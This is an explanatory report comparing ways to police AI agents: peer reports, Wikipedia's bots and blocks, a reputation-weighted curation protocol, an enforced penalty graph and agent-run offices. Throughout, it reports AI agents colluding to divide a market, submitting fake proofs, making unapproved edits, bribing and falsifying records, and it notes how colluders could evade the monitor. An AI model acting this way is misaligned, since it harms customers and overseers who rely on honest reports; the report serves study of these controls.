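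Ye and Steinhardt suggest requiring each agent to review a randomly chosen peer every few rounds to keep its place. This would produce reports even from reluctant agents. It would also make false accusations much less valuable, because an accuser could no longer choose to target its strongest rival. A reviewer might still falsely accuse the peer it was assigned, so the system would need to check these reviews as well.

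They also propose giving less weight to a report against a direct competitor. In the advertising simulation, the system could give less weight to an accusation from an agent selling a similar product. But competitors often watch one another most closely, as prover-beta did after it lost a problem, so giving their reports much less weight would lose some of the best evidence.

### Accusers who work together

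Fan groups on Weibo, a Chinese social network, already mass-report posts that they say smear their favourite celebrities. A group of AI agents could do the same with much less effort. *GroupGuard* (2026) describes attacks in which several agents repeatedly discredit one target, whether or not its views are correct.

EscRepVote offers some protection, because every agent that contributes to a rejected accusation loses reputation. A group can weaken this protection by taking turns. Five agents with clean records can each force a separate check of the same innocent agent, and each accuser loses reputation only once. If each check has an independent 5 percent chance of error, the target has about a 77 percent chance of surviving all five. Fifty such accusers would reduce that to 8 percent.

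Ye and Steinhardt saw a few bad agents try to recruit others but did not test organised groups, and their mathematical analysis follows one agent at a time. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) shows how such a test could work. Its simulation of scientific peer review places two organised groups of five among 50 agents and lets reviewers mark a rival's paper two levels below its honest score. The system audits each dishonest score with a 1 percent chance and suspends offenders for two rounds, so the average penalty per dishonest score is only a fiftieth of a round. Adding similar groups to the advertising market would show whether EscRepVote can resist them.

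An agent that could easily get a new identity would not need a ring. It could shed its bad reputation, just as Halpern, Kash and Logan warn that it could escape a fine. An agent with two false reports has a score of 0.17, but if it rejoins as a newcomer, its score returns to 0.667 and it can again force a check on its own. Giving newcomers a lower starting score would prevent this, but honest newcomers that see something wrong would then be ignored.

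### False accusations that remove nobody

Removal was the only penalty in these simulations. A temporary suspension would do less harm to a wrongly reported agent and be easier to undo, though it would also deter violations less.

A false accusation can do damage even when no penalty follows. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines agents that damage correct work after someone wrongly blames them for a fault. In its test cases, the agent can't access the evidence that would clear it, for example because it is in a remote system. The agent should leave the work alone and ask for that evidence, but it may instead accept the blame and start changing the work. If it does, a rival in a competitive market would gain from the accusation even if the verifier rejected it.

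## Removing entries and suspending contributors in shared knowledge bases

Banning an agent does not remove what it has already written. If someone had suspended prover-theta halfway through the DeepMind run, its fake proofs would have stayed in the library for other agents to copy. A shared knowledge base therefore needs ways to remove bad entries and to stop whoever keeps adding them.

On Wikipedia, any editor can undo another's change, but only administrators, whom the editors elect, can block an account. Johnson reviewed Wikipedia and similar sites before designing *Deliberative Curation*, a 2026 protocol for AI agents. The protocol keeps several of Wikipedia's rules but does not let individual contributors undo an entry.

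### One bad edit

Suppose someone replaces a paragraph of a Wikipedia article with an insult. The change goes live immediately, and the first response may come from ClueBot NG, a program that looks for vandalism and reverts it by restoring the previous version.

According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, the bot compares the words and two-word phrases in an edit with those in past edits that people have classified as vandalism or as constructive. A neural network combines the results with other statistics and gives the edit a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, the bot reverts the edit, which can take ten seconds or more, and leaves a warning on the editor's talk page.

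The bot's operators choose the share of constructive edits they are willing to revert by mistake, and the software finds the threshold that catches the most vandalism within that limit. The limit is 0.1 percent, which lets the bot catch about 40 percent of vandalism. Under an earlier limit of 0.25 percent, it caught about 55 percent.

The table applies both settings to the example from the start of this report, in which 20 of 1,000 submissions break a rule.

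| Checker | Bad edits caught | Good edits caught | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier example (catches 90%, 5% false positives) | 18 | 49 | 73% |
| ClueBot NG at 0.25% | 11 | 2.5 | 18% |
| ClueBot NG at 0.1% | 8 | 1 | 11% |

Even if a bot misses 60 percent of vandalism, people can still undo what it misses. A wrongful revert may be harder to repair if it drives away a new contributor, so the strict limit on wrongful reverts seems sensible for a bot that acts without human approval.

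Several filters reduce the bot's mistakes further. It does not revert edits by people with a long record and few warnings, and it normally reverts the same person on the same page only once a day. If the bot reverts a good edit, the editor can therefore make it again, delete the warning and report the error. A vandal can also repeat an edit, but then a person has to deal with it. Administrators can switch the bot off by changing one page.

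Volunteers also watch a list of recent changes. Before ClueBot NG existed, *The Signpost* (2009), Wikipedia's community newspaper, described a study in which the median time to correct vandalism was four minutes. The bot stopped working four times in early 2011, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (2013) found that the time to revert an edit almost doubled during these outages, but that editors eventually undid the bad edits.

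Automated enforcement can also weaken without anyone deciding that it should. ClueBot NG made 1,500 to 2,500 reverts a day between 2010 and early 2013, but only 150 to 200 a day in the first half of 2023. When Samwalton9-WMF (2023) asked why, in *What is the monthly edit rate of ClueBot NG?*, the bot's maintainer replied that the settings had not changed and that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever retrained the model. Vandalism may have declined, or other filters may have stopped more of it first. The maintainer also suspected that limited computing power was holding the bot back, but he had little time to investigate.

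The bot's error rate seems to have fallen over the same period. Editors restored about 16 percent of the edits it reverted in its early days and about 8 percent by June 2023, though some of the reverts they undid were probably correct.

### When editors undo each other

If anyone can undo an edit, two editors who disagree can keep restoring their own versions indefinitely. Under Wikipedia's edit warring policy, an editor may not make more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours. A first offence usually leads to a 24-hour block.

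Being right about the article does not excuse an editor who breaks the revert limit, so an administrator can count the reverts without first settling a dispute about medieval history or vaccine trials. The count is as easy to check as the copied photograph in the earlier example. An editor who breaks the limit by mistake can undo their own last revert and may avoid the block.

Exceptions to the limit include reverting obvious vandalism, clear copyright violations and edits by banned users. Without these exceptions, a vandal could use up a defender's three reverts and then keep vandalising. But an editor might call an opponent's honest edit vandalism to escape the limit, so the policy excludes biased edits and good-faith changes from its definition of vandalism. Administrators should not normally use their powers in disputes they are personally involved in.

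Nothing detects a fourth revert automatically, so an administrator has to notice it or receive a report. The limit of three reverts a day per person also favours the larger side. Under this rule, the 24 objectors in the DeepMind library could have reverted one entry 72 times in a day, and the 14 cheats 42 times. Administrators can still block people who take turns reverting, but a per-person limit gives people a reason to pose as several contributors.

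### One persistent vandal

If the person who posted the insult comes back, editors revert the new edits and post increasingly severe warnings. If the vandalism continues after sufficient warning, Wikipedia's page on cleaning up vandalism tells editors to report the vandal on a noticeboard that administrators watch. An administrator can then block the account. Blocks usually get longer with repeated offences, in line with Ostrom's graduated sanctions, and the blocking policy says they are meant to prevent rather than punish.

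Vandalism is the easy case because almost everyone agrees on what it is. A knowledgeable editor who bullies others for years is much harder to deal with. The Arbitration Committee, which editors elect, handles these disputes. It judges how people behaved, not whether an article is accurate. It can restrict an editor or a page to one revert a day, or ban an editor from reverting altogether.

Editors can also collectively decide to exclude a contributor. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’* reports that Sanger was banned indefinitely in 2026 after other editors concluded that he was calling on his followers elsewhere to influence Wikipedia's content. Sanger, who has long accused the site of left-wing bias, presented the ban as further proof, but Wikipedia editors reject that account. Any group that can expel its critics will face accusations of bias,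 even when it has followed its own rules.

### An AI agent that Wikipedia blocked

In March 2026, Wikipedia's editors used these powers against an AI agent called TomWikiAssist. Its account began editing in the first week of the month and wrote articles on subjects such as constitutional AI. Editors flagged the account around 6 March. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) identifies the agent's operator as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent.

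The evidence was unusually clear because the agent had written on its user page that an AI agent operated the account. Wikipedia requires bots to get approval before editing, and this agent had none. Gizmodo reports that Wikipedia blocked it indefinitely for running unapproved bot scripts. The agent later wrote on its blog, "I hadn't filed for approval, I was editing at scale, I got blocked. Fair". An agent that hid what it was might have lasted longer, so a rule like this most easily catches agents that disclose they are AI.

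One editor stopped the agent before the formal block. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the editor posted a string of characters that triggers safety features in systems based on Anthropic's Claude models, and the agent went silent. Posting such a string doesn't require an administrator's permission, so the method is fast but easy to misuse against a legitimate agent. It also works only on models that respond to the string.

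After the block, the agent could still write on its own talk page, as blocked accounts usually can. Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked it asked there what its purpose was, and it answered. It later lost access to that page as well. The block protected the encyclopaedia, but it did not stop the agent from publishing blog posts that criticised the editors involved. Those complaints took the agent almost no effort to write.

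Wikipedia's defences were slower to reveal another group of agents. On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the site, announced that it had found unapproved edits by agents that it believes OpenAI operated. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that some of the edits were attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other websites. The foundation found the edits while investigating whether its sites had been affected by the kind of agent activity already reported elsewhere. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the foundation as saying that the edits were not on pages visible to general readers. Volunteers who look for damage to articles may have had little reason to check the edited pages.

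### How an entry gets in and out of Johnson's system

Wikipedia publishes edits first and relies on people to remove bad ones. Johnson instead holds back each new entry while other agents can object.

1. Propose: an agent submits an entry. The system checks its format, looks for duplicates, confirms that the agent's reputation is high enough, and notifies agents that follow the topic.
2. Wait: other agents have a few hours to object, for example three for a routine topic and six for a sensitive one. If none does, the entry becomes active.
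3. Discuss: an objection leads to a formal review. Reviewers can exchange arguments until a deadline, and nobody can vote yet.
4. Vote: each reviewer votes for, against or neutral and gives a reason from a fixed list, such as "unsourced". The votes stay hidden until voting closes.
5. Arbitrate: if the vote is too close, a trusted agent or panel decides whether the process was fair. If someone contests that decision too, the system freezes the entry and refers it to a person.
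6. Challenge: a trusted agent can dispute an active entry, which goes to a new panel that excludes the original reviewers.

A vote counts for more if the reviewer has a good record. In the simulation, the system accepts an entry if the weighted total reaches 0.6 and rejects it if the total falls to −0.3, with at least three reviewers required in either case. Suppose three reviewers with a weight of 0.3 each vote for an entry and two with a weight of 0.8 each vote against it. The total is 0.9 − 1.6 = −0.7, so the system rejects the entry even though a majority voted for it.

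Removing an active entry is harder than blocking a proposed one. A single objection prevents a proposed entry from being accepted automatically, but challenging an active entry requires a trusted agent, a larger panel and a higher voting threshold. An entry that became active only because nobody objected for three hours gets the same protection as one that survived a full debate. Journals create a similar imbalance when they require stronger evidence to retract a paper than to reject it.

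Any agent can file an urgent report about illegal content, leaked personal data or immediate harm. If a designated reviewer finds the report credible, the system quarantines the entry, hiding it during a full review. An agent that files an unfounded urgent report loses more reputation than one that loses an ordinary dispute.

### Contributor tiers and rewards for dissent

The protocol has three tiers of contributor. Newcomers can submit entries, which get extra scrutiny, but cannot review entries or file disputes. Established agents can review entries. Trusted agents can also file disputes, and some can act as arbiters. Agents move up by taking part often enough and building a good record, which gradually counts for less if they become inactive.

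An agent gains reputation when it votes with the final decision and loses reputation when it votes against it. On its own, this rule would encourage reviewers to vote the way they expect others to vote. A reviewer that thinks an entry is false but expects the rest to approve it would protect its reputation by approving it too.

Johnson offsets this in several ways. An agent whose dispute leads to a retraction earns a bonus, and in the simulation everyone who had approved the entry loses a lot of reputation. Reviewers also earn a small bonus for joining the discussion, whichever side wins. Because votes are hidden, agents cannot copy a respected colleague's vote, though they can still copy the opinion the colleague gave in the discussion.

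The bonus for a successful dispute could encourage agents to challenge everything, so agents lose reputation for failed disputes, and each can file only a limited number in a given period. Johnson took that limit from Wikipedia's three-revert rule. The contributor of an entry that survives a challenge also earns a bonus, because agents might otherwise submit only bland entries that nobody would dispute.

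### Sanctions for agents that may not fear them

Penalties in the protocol start with a warning, followed by limits on how much an agent can submit, loss of privileges and finally a ban. More serious violations count for more. Wikipedia treats vandals similarly, but an agent that keeps no memory may not know about its last warning. Longtime Wikipedia editors lose colleagues and a reputation when they are banned, but a ban may have little effect on an agent because its operator can start another copy.

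Johnson still values deterrence, since some agents keep records and some operators pay attention, but he also wants each penalty to limit the damage an agent can do. If an agent submits 100 bad entries an hour and the system allows it two, the damage falls by 98 percent even if the agent never learns of the limit. At the higher levels the system also notifies the operator, who can remember the penalty and repair the agent.

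Some agents misbehave because their software is faulty. The protocol treats random errors, such as duplicate submissions or votes that follow no pattern, as signs of a fault. It treats a consistent bias, such as repeatedly voting against good entries, as a sign of bad intent. A faulty agent goes into quarantine, where its votes count for less and its submissions wait in a low-priority queue, but it does not move closer to a ban.

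The quarantine has a time limit, after which an agent that is still broken faces the ordinary penalties. Without a limit, reviewers would keep wasting time on its submissions. A malicious agent might still add random errors to its behaviour to get the milder treatment, at least for a while.

### Testing the protocol against majority vote

Johnson tested parts of the protocol with 100 simple simulated agents, not language models. Each agent followed a fixed type of behaviour. For example, honest agents voted according to an entry's true quality, lazy agents approved everything, and sycophants copied the reviewer with the highest reputation. "Adaptive" agents built up trust and then exploited it.

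In the moderate scenario, 40 agents were honest and 10 malicious. In the harder one, 25 were honest and 20 malicious, and more agents gamed the rules or exploited trust. Each run had 1,000 entries, half of them good, and five reviewers per entry. Johnson ran each version 30 times and measured the share of accepted entries that were good.

| Method | Moderate scenario | Harder scenario |
|---|---|---|
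| Full protocol | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| Weighted votes without discussion | 82.5% | 80.3% |
| Majority vote | 79.1% | 74.0% |
| One agent decides everything | 69.0% | 62.1% |
| No review | 50.9% | 43.0% |
| Full protocol without hidden votes | 74.4% | 72.1% |

The protocol's lead over majority vote grew from 3.5 to 6.7 percentage points as bad agents became more common. In the harder scenario, it accepted 97 percent of good entries, compared with 90 percent under majority vote, so its lead did not come from rejecting more good entries. But about one in five of the entries it accepted was still not good. The simulation covered only two scenarios, so it cannot show at what point the protocol would fail.

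Most of the lead came from weighting votes by reputation. Without this weighting, the protocol scored 79.4 and 73.8 percent, almost the same as majority vote. Discussion made no statistically significant difference, but the simulation modelled it only as a boost to participants' accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about real arguments between language models.

Hiding votes had the largest effect of any single feature, and without it the protocol did worse than majority vote. Johnson concludes that designers should hide votes before they try anything more complicated. The advice is easy to follow and seems sound, but the size of the effect depends on his choice to program a tenth of the agents to copy others. Real models might copy more or less often, or copy from the discussion instead of from votes.

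Johnson's simulation provides no evidence about sanctions, because no agent received one. Reputation weighting may have made bad agents harmless before they reached the thresholds for sanctions, or the thresholds may have been too lenient. His tables list 3.3 to 6.8 percent of honest and broken agents as wrongly sanctioned under the full protocol, but the same percentages appear in runs with sanctions switched off, so they cannot be a real rate of wrongful penalties. The simulation also leaves out the waiting period for objections and the arbitration stage, although Johnson expects most entries to go through the waiting period alone.

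To test his protocol on real data, Johnson replayed 202,315 human ratings from Community Notes, where users of the social network X write notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. The protocol matched the system's final decision on 98.9 percent of 1,670 notes, compared with 99.1 percent for majority vote. It matched about three more notes than majority vote among the 198 with 5 to 15 ratings, but about seven fewer among the 222 with more than 200 ratings. Weighting by reputation may be most useful where reviewers are scarce.

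### Fast undo or careful review

| | Wikipedia | Johnson's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who may undo an entry | Any editor, immediately | No agent alone; a trusted agent can start a dispute, which a panel decides |
| Who may ban | Administrators, the Arbitration Committee, or editors collectively | The system, after repeated violations |
| Cost of a wrongful removal | Usually low, because anyone can restore the text | Higher, because resubmission requires a waiting period and new evidence or a substantial revision |
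| Cost of a missed bad entry | Readers see it until someone undoes it | The wait may stop it, but it is hard to remove once active |
| Appeal | A blocked editor can usually still write on their talk page | Arbitration and then human review for entries; no hearing for banned agents |
| Several accounts under one operator | The revert limit applies to the person | New accounts have little influence |

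Wikipedia can let anyone undo an edit because restoring it is just as easy. This works less well when other work depends on an entry. If an agent removes a proof that ten others cite, restoring it an hour later does not undo what happened in between. Johnson's slower procedure makes more sense in such cases, provided that someone can hide the entry while the panel decides.

Johnson's waiting period would need to be much shorter for fast-moving agents. The DeepMind run up to the last problem took less than an hour and a half, so a three-hour wait would have kept every proof out of the library. That would have stopped cheats from spreading their method through accepted fakes, but it would also have stopped honest agents from learning from one another. He allows for waits of minutes, since agents can respond to a notification within seconds.

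Neither system can depend on good conduct to keep out false information. Johnson points out that an agent may follow every rule and have no bad intent, yet still invent a plausible source. If reviewers accept the entry, other agents can cite it as evidence for new ones. Wikipedia has had the same problem when a journalist repeats an unsourced claim from the site and an editor then cites the journalist's article to support it, but agents could do the same in minutes.

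### One operator, many accounts

A banned vandal can open another account, and one person can use several accounts to get round the revert limit. Wikipedia's edit warring policy counts reverts by person, so three reverts from each of two accounts count as six. Editors may also revert edits from a banned person's new accounts without limit. Both rules depend on someone recognising that the accounts belong to the same person.

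Johnson relies more on giving new accounts' votes little weight. Suppose a newcomer's vote had a weight of 0.05 and a trusted agent's had a weight of 0.8. An operator would need 16 new accounts to match one trusted agent, but a program can create 16 or even 16,000 accounts in seconds. Johnson concedes that enough new accounts could outweigh the legitimate reviewers.

His own tier rules should stop that attack, because newcomers cannot review. An operator would first have to earn each account a good record, but could do so with little effort by using a language model to write acceptable entries. Reviewers choose which entries to review, and under the simulation's settings a vote needs only three of them. Three accounts with good records could therefore approve anything their operator submitted on a topic that few others follow. They wouldn't need to vote if nobody objected during the waiting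 period.

The simulation did not test this, because it used a fixed population of 100 agents. Johnson suggests charging operators to register and limiting how fast anyone can create accounts. Counting votes and disputes per operator, as Wikipedia counts reverts per person, would also help if the system could verify who runs each agent.

Even that would not make the reviewers independent, since agents from a hundred honest operators may all run on the same model. The protocol does not require a mix of models, though it may attract one by letting any established agent review.

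## Agents appointed to enforce rules

In Johnson's protocol, agents judge one another's entries, but a separate program carries out the result. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes two other arrangements, both from older research on multi-agent systems. In one, special "guardian" agents, rather than peers, watch the others and can fine or exclude violators. In the other, any agent that detects a violation can penalise it directly.

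A separate office doesn't depend on volunteers, and its penalties are less likely to start feuds between peers. But if it makes a mistake or abuses its power, there may be nobody else who can act.

### A published graph of penalties

In January 2026, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, proposed keeping rules and penalties entirely outside the agents. They build on "electronic institutions", which *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes as machine-readable sets of roles and norms, with software that admits agents and applies sanctions. The proposal has three parts:

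- Governance graph: every agent has a status, such as active, warned, fined or suspended. Arrows between the statuses show which changes are allowed, what evidence triggers them and what penalty follows. Some arrows lead back to good standing.
- Manifest: a public file sets out the rules in a form that agents, operators and auditors can all check.
- Governance engine: a monitor called the Oracle looks for violations in action logs and other observable records. A second program, the Controller, then changes the agent's status and applies the penalty.

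In the version the researchers tested, the Controller can follow only arrows that appear in the manifest, so it cannot invent a harsher penalty for an agent that someone dislikes. It records each step in a log that nobody can edit afterwards.

The smallest graph has two statuses, active and suspended, and about three settings. It treats a minor slip and a serious conspiracy the same way. A graph with warnings, fines and several ways to return to active status can treat them differently, but it needs at least 18 settings, any of which could be set wrongly.

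Pierucci and colleagues argue that this approach also makes large groups easier to check. Checking every pair among 100 agents for bad interactions would take 4,950 tests, whereas a designer has to verify the graph only once. This seems too optimistic, because verifying the graph includes confirming that penalties exceed the gains from violations, and those gains may grow as more agents join in. A larger group may also find more ways to hide evidence from the Oracle.

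### One path through the graph

A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, tests the proposal in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on total output. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) used two firms and two products. Each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and its rival has the opposite costs. The price of each product is

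P = 100 − Q/2

where Q is the number of units that both firms make of it. The table compares ordinary competition, in which neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output, with a divided market, in which each firm makes only its cheaper product.

| | Each firm's output of its cheaper product | Each firm's output of the other product | Price | Profit per firm per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
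| Competition | 46.7 | 26.7 | $63.33 | $1,444 |
| Divided market | 60 | 0 | $70 | $1,800 |

When the firms divide the market, each earns an extra $356 a round, while customers pay more for fewer goods. Suppose one firm has settled into this pattern. The penalties below come from the experiment, but the round numbers are illustrative.

1. Active to Warning: in round 5, the Oracle finds that the firm has specialised heavily for several rounds. The Controller issues a public warning, which costs the firm nothing.
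2. Warning to Fined: the firm carries on, and in round 8 the Controller takes 35 percent of its profit, or $630. Repeated violations would raise the rate to 75 and then 100 percent.
3. Fined to Credited: the firm makes both products in rounds 9 and 10. Two rounds of recovery earn it a credit, which it spends to reduce its penalty.
4. Credited to Active: after a short period of rehabilitation, the firm returns to good standing.

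If the firm had kept dividing the market, it could have been suspended for a fixed period, for example five rounds, with its output forced to zero.

In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' version of the deterrence condition, the expected penalty must at least equal the gain from colluding. A 35 percent fine removes the gain if the firm pays it in at least 56 percent of rounds (356/630). A 100 percent fine removes it if the firm pays in at least one round in five.

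Suspension works less well in such a small market because it gives the other firm a monopoly. That firm, limited to 100 units, could earn about $3,025 a round, more than twice its competitive profit, even if it had helped to divide the market.

### What the enforced graph changed

The experiment compared three conditions. In the first, agents had no rule against collusion. In the second, their prompts prohibited colluding, dividing markets and restricting output, and included a warning that their decisions might be monitored. In the third, the governance engine applied the graph and sent every firm a notice each round. The agents could not talk to each other, but they kept notes on their strategy and were instructed to maximise long-run profit.

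In three of the six pairs of firms, both firms ran on the same model (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash). The other three pairs each combined two of those models. Each pair played 15 runs per condition, for 90 runs per condition and 270 in all.

The study grades collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how much the firms specialise and how concentrated production becomes. In the market above, a competing firm devotes about 64 percent of its output to its cheaper product. A share above about 84 percent is enough for a grade of 4.

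| | No rule | Written prohibition | Enforced graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The average grade fell in all six pairings under the enforced graph, so the result does not depend on one model. The threat of penalties was rarely enough on its own, since the engine took action in 81 of the 90 runs. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. The Controller blocked another 244 suspension requests because the firms had not coordinated for long enough.

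The main weakness is that the Oracle monitored much the same signs of specialisation and concentration that the researchers used to grade the outcome. The notices also told firms to diversify. Firms could follow that advice and still collude. If each made 35 units of its cheaper product and 25 of the other, the price would be $70, exactly as in the divided market, and each would earn $1,550. Yet they would be less specialised than competing firms, so the study would record no evidence of collusion. (The Oracle also looks for firms whose outputs stay too similar, which might catch this.)

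The study reports profits but not the prices customers paid. Total profit fell from about $79,800 without a rule to $66,800 under the graph, but fines probably caused part of that fall. The study also does not report how often the Oracle penalised firms that were competing honestly.

### Why the written prohibition did little

The written prohibition did not help consistently. It reduced the average grade for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60.

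Pierucci and colleagues blame the lack of a penalty. They use Crawford and Ostrom's grammar for rules, in which a complete rule specifies who must do what, under which conditions, and what happens if they don't (the "or else"). The prohibition mentioned "regulatory scrutiny" but no penalty, and none followed, so q was zero in the deterrence condition.

That explanation is incomplete, because ten of the twelve models in the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues always obeyed a command that carried no fine. Buying from an uncertified vendor is a single act that a model can easily recognise as a violation, but market division develops over many rounds, and a firm that makes more of its cheaper product may appear to be doing ordinary business. The prohibition also included an instruction for each firm to choose the output that maximised its own profit, the same goal that had led firms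 to divide the market.

Under the enforced graph, by contrast, every firm regularly received notices about whether its behaviour was acceptable and how to correct it. No group received these notices without the fines, so the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the fines. One published notice, from round 25, warned a firm of a 100 percent penalty rate, although the firm had last paid a fine in round 11. The notices may therefore have influenced firms even when they paid no fine.

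### When the officeholder is an agent

The Oracle in the Cournot experiment is an ordinary program that compares numbers with thresholds, so a firm cannot flatter or bribe it. A rule against misleading research would need an enforcer that can read and judge, probably a language model, and that enforcer might misuse its position.

Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, studied agents in government roles, such as a treasury, a parliament or a court. They compared three structures, and they stress that the labels do not describe real countries:

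- "Communist": 21 agents, with power concentrated in a small executive and a central planning authority.
- "Socialist": 23 agents, including an elected parliament, a constitutional court and representatives of workers and cooperatives.
- "Federal": 28 agents, with a separate executive, legislature and judiciary, and an audit office.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, checked 28,112 transcript segments for abuses such as bribery, falsified records and blocked audits. A run counted as a governance failure if at least one segment passed set thresholds for severity and confidence. The table gives the share of runs that failed, and each figure is based on 8 to 12 runs.

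| Model | "Communist" | "Socialist" | "Federal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that structure affects corruption more than the choice of model does, at least among models that do not fail almost every time. Changing the structure moved the failure rates of GPT-5 mini and Claude by 57.5 and 70 percentage points, while the two models differed by between 5 and 47.5 points within the same structure.

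The claim is much weaker across all the models. Under the "socialist" structure, failure rates ranged from 10 percent for Claude to 100 percent for Qwen 3.5 2B, a wider gap than changing the structure produced within any one model. The ranking of the structures also varied between models. GPT-5 mini did worst under concentrated power, while Claude did worst in the "federal" system, despite its courts and audit office.

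The small number of runs adds a lot of uncertainty. For GPT-5 mini, the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap, at 7 to 65 percent under the "socialist" structure and 47 to 99.7 percent under the "communist" one. The structures also differ in their number of agents, their offices and their economies, and the study cannot show which difference matters. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) uses stricter controls for this kind of claim. It compares changing the rules with using a more capable model, and tests versions in which the supposed mechanism has been broken.

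Another problem is that the judge is a model, which can flag honest segments by mistake. On 200 segments that human readers also judged, 82 percent of Gemini's flags were correct, and it found 74 percent of the corrupt segments. Vedanta and Kumaraguru infer that their rates are slightly too low, but one false flag can make a whole run count as a failure. The 180 runs average about 156 segments each. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest segments, independently, an entirely honest run of that length would have a 79 percent chance of failing. The severity and confidence thresholds should remove some false flags, but Vedanta and Kumaraguru did not check whole runs against human judgement.

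The study ran GPT-5 mini without the political labels and found a broadly similar pattern, so the labels alone probably don't explain the failures. According to the abstract, light safeguards sometimes reduce the risk, but the paper's table of safeguard tests marks every one as "not run". The study also doesn't measure enforcers separately from other officials, so it cannot show how often an agent with the power to punish would abuse that power.

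### Managers, salaries and elections

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, August 2026) gives that power to one identifiable agent in a public goods game adapted for five agents. Each agent starts a round with 20 tokens, and every token put in the pot returns 0.32 tokens to each player. Workers see only the group's total contribution, while a manager sees what each agent gave. The manager can spend up to ten tokens on punishment, with each token spent taking three from the target, and up to another ten on rewards.

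An agent that keeps all 20 tokens earns 13.6 more than if it had contributed them. The manager can cancel that gain by spending five tokens, so its budget can deter two complete free-riders but not three. It pays for punishment out of its own earnings, but if a punished free-rider then contributes 20 tokens, the manager gets back 6.4, more than the five it spent. Because only the manager can punish, it also has no reason to wait for another agent to do so.

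Seyedin and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3, in twelve experiments that varied the manager, the messages and the rules. They report that Grok went from cooperating in 16 percent of its decisions to 100 percent once a manager could punish it. However, the groups with managers could also talk, and in a separate experiment talk alone raised Grok's cooperation to 95 percent. Qwen reached 62 percent with talk alone and 56 to 76 percent with talk and a manager. Communication may therefore explain most of the improvement.

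Mixed groups that could talk in both conditions give a fairer comparison. With an elected manager, they cooperated in 99 to 100 percent of decisions. Cooperation was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower without a manager in the five mixes that included Qwen, but only half a point lower in the one that did not. A manager seems most useful when a group contains persistent free-riders.

When the enforcer's job carried a salary of five tokens a round, agents competed for it by offering private favours in return for votes. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok made such offers only when the job was paid. With the salary, Qwen's rate rose from 12 to 26 offers per 100 agent-rounds and Claude's from 20 to 23.8. GPT-4o made no offers in either condition. Agents kept only 18 percent of the traceable deals. An enforcer that owes its position to such deals may be slow to punish its supporters, although the study did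 not measure this.

Elections almost never removed a manager. Single-model groups kept the incumbent in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced it in four of 48. An incumbent could vote for itself, so it needed only one other supporter to win if every other candidate received one vote. These results are weak evidence that agents tolerate bad leaders, because the mixed groups were cooperating almost perfectly and had little reason to change managers.

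Claude and GPT-4o broke none of their promises about contributions when everyone could see the punishments, but broke 2.0 and 2.4 percent of them when punishment was anonymous. Qwen broke about 21 percent either way. A program extracted explicit numbers from the promises, and GPT-4o-mini interpreted vaguer ones, so some of these small differences may be classification errors.

Each version ran only two to five times, and the paper gives no measure of variation. Gemini cooperated in 96 percent of decisions in one experiment and 55.5 percent in another, although neither allowed communication or had a manager. Differences of a few points therefore mean little. Any contribution above zero counted as cooperation, so an agent that gave half its tokens every round scored 100 percent.

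### One office or many peers

One argument for a central enforcer is that it can act quickly and consistently, because it does not have to gather votes and can apply the same penalties to everyone. An auditor can also reconstruct what it did from a single log. In the Cournot runs that needed enforcement, the first sanction took effect in about round 5 on average. No group of peers played the same market, so the experiment does not show that a central enforcer is faster. The experiment produced the logs an auditor would need, but nobody tested whether auditors could find an abuse in them.

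A central office also avoids the second-order free-rider problem, because its operator can pay for the work. Agents have fewer chances to retaliate against a program than against one another, although most of the evidence for feuds comes from experiments with humans. Among language models, badly aimed punishment is better documented than feuding, and *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* provides an example.

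Peers, however, may notice violations that a monitor was never designed to detect, and an attacker would have to deceive or corrupt many peers. DeepMind's grader and the SEC were both central enforcers, and the witnesses who spotted their mistakes could not overrule them. A governance graph would not have helped DeepMind's agents if the graph's Oracle had relied on the same faulty check. Whoever can edit the manifest can also change the rules for every agent at once.

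Replacing one officer with a panel reduces this risk without giving every agent the power to punish. If each officer has an independent 5 percent chance of being corrupt, a three-member panel will have a corrupt majority only about 0.7 percent of the time. The benefit shrinks if all the officers run on the same model.

Agents seem to prefer leaving punishment to an authority. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents discussed and wrote their own rules in 30 runs. No group proposed that agents pay to punish one another. Whenever groups wanted penalties, they left them to the simulation or to an "Overseer". Agents may therefore accept a central office more easily, but their preference doesn't show that the office would work better.

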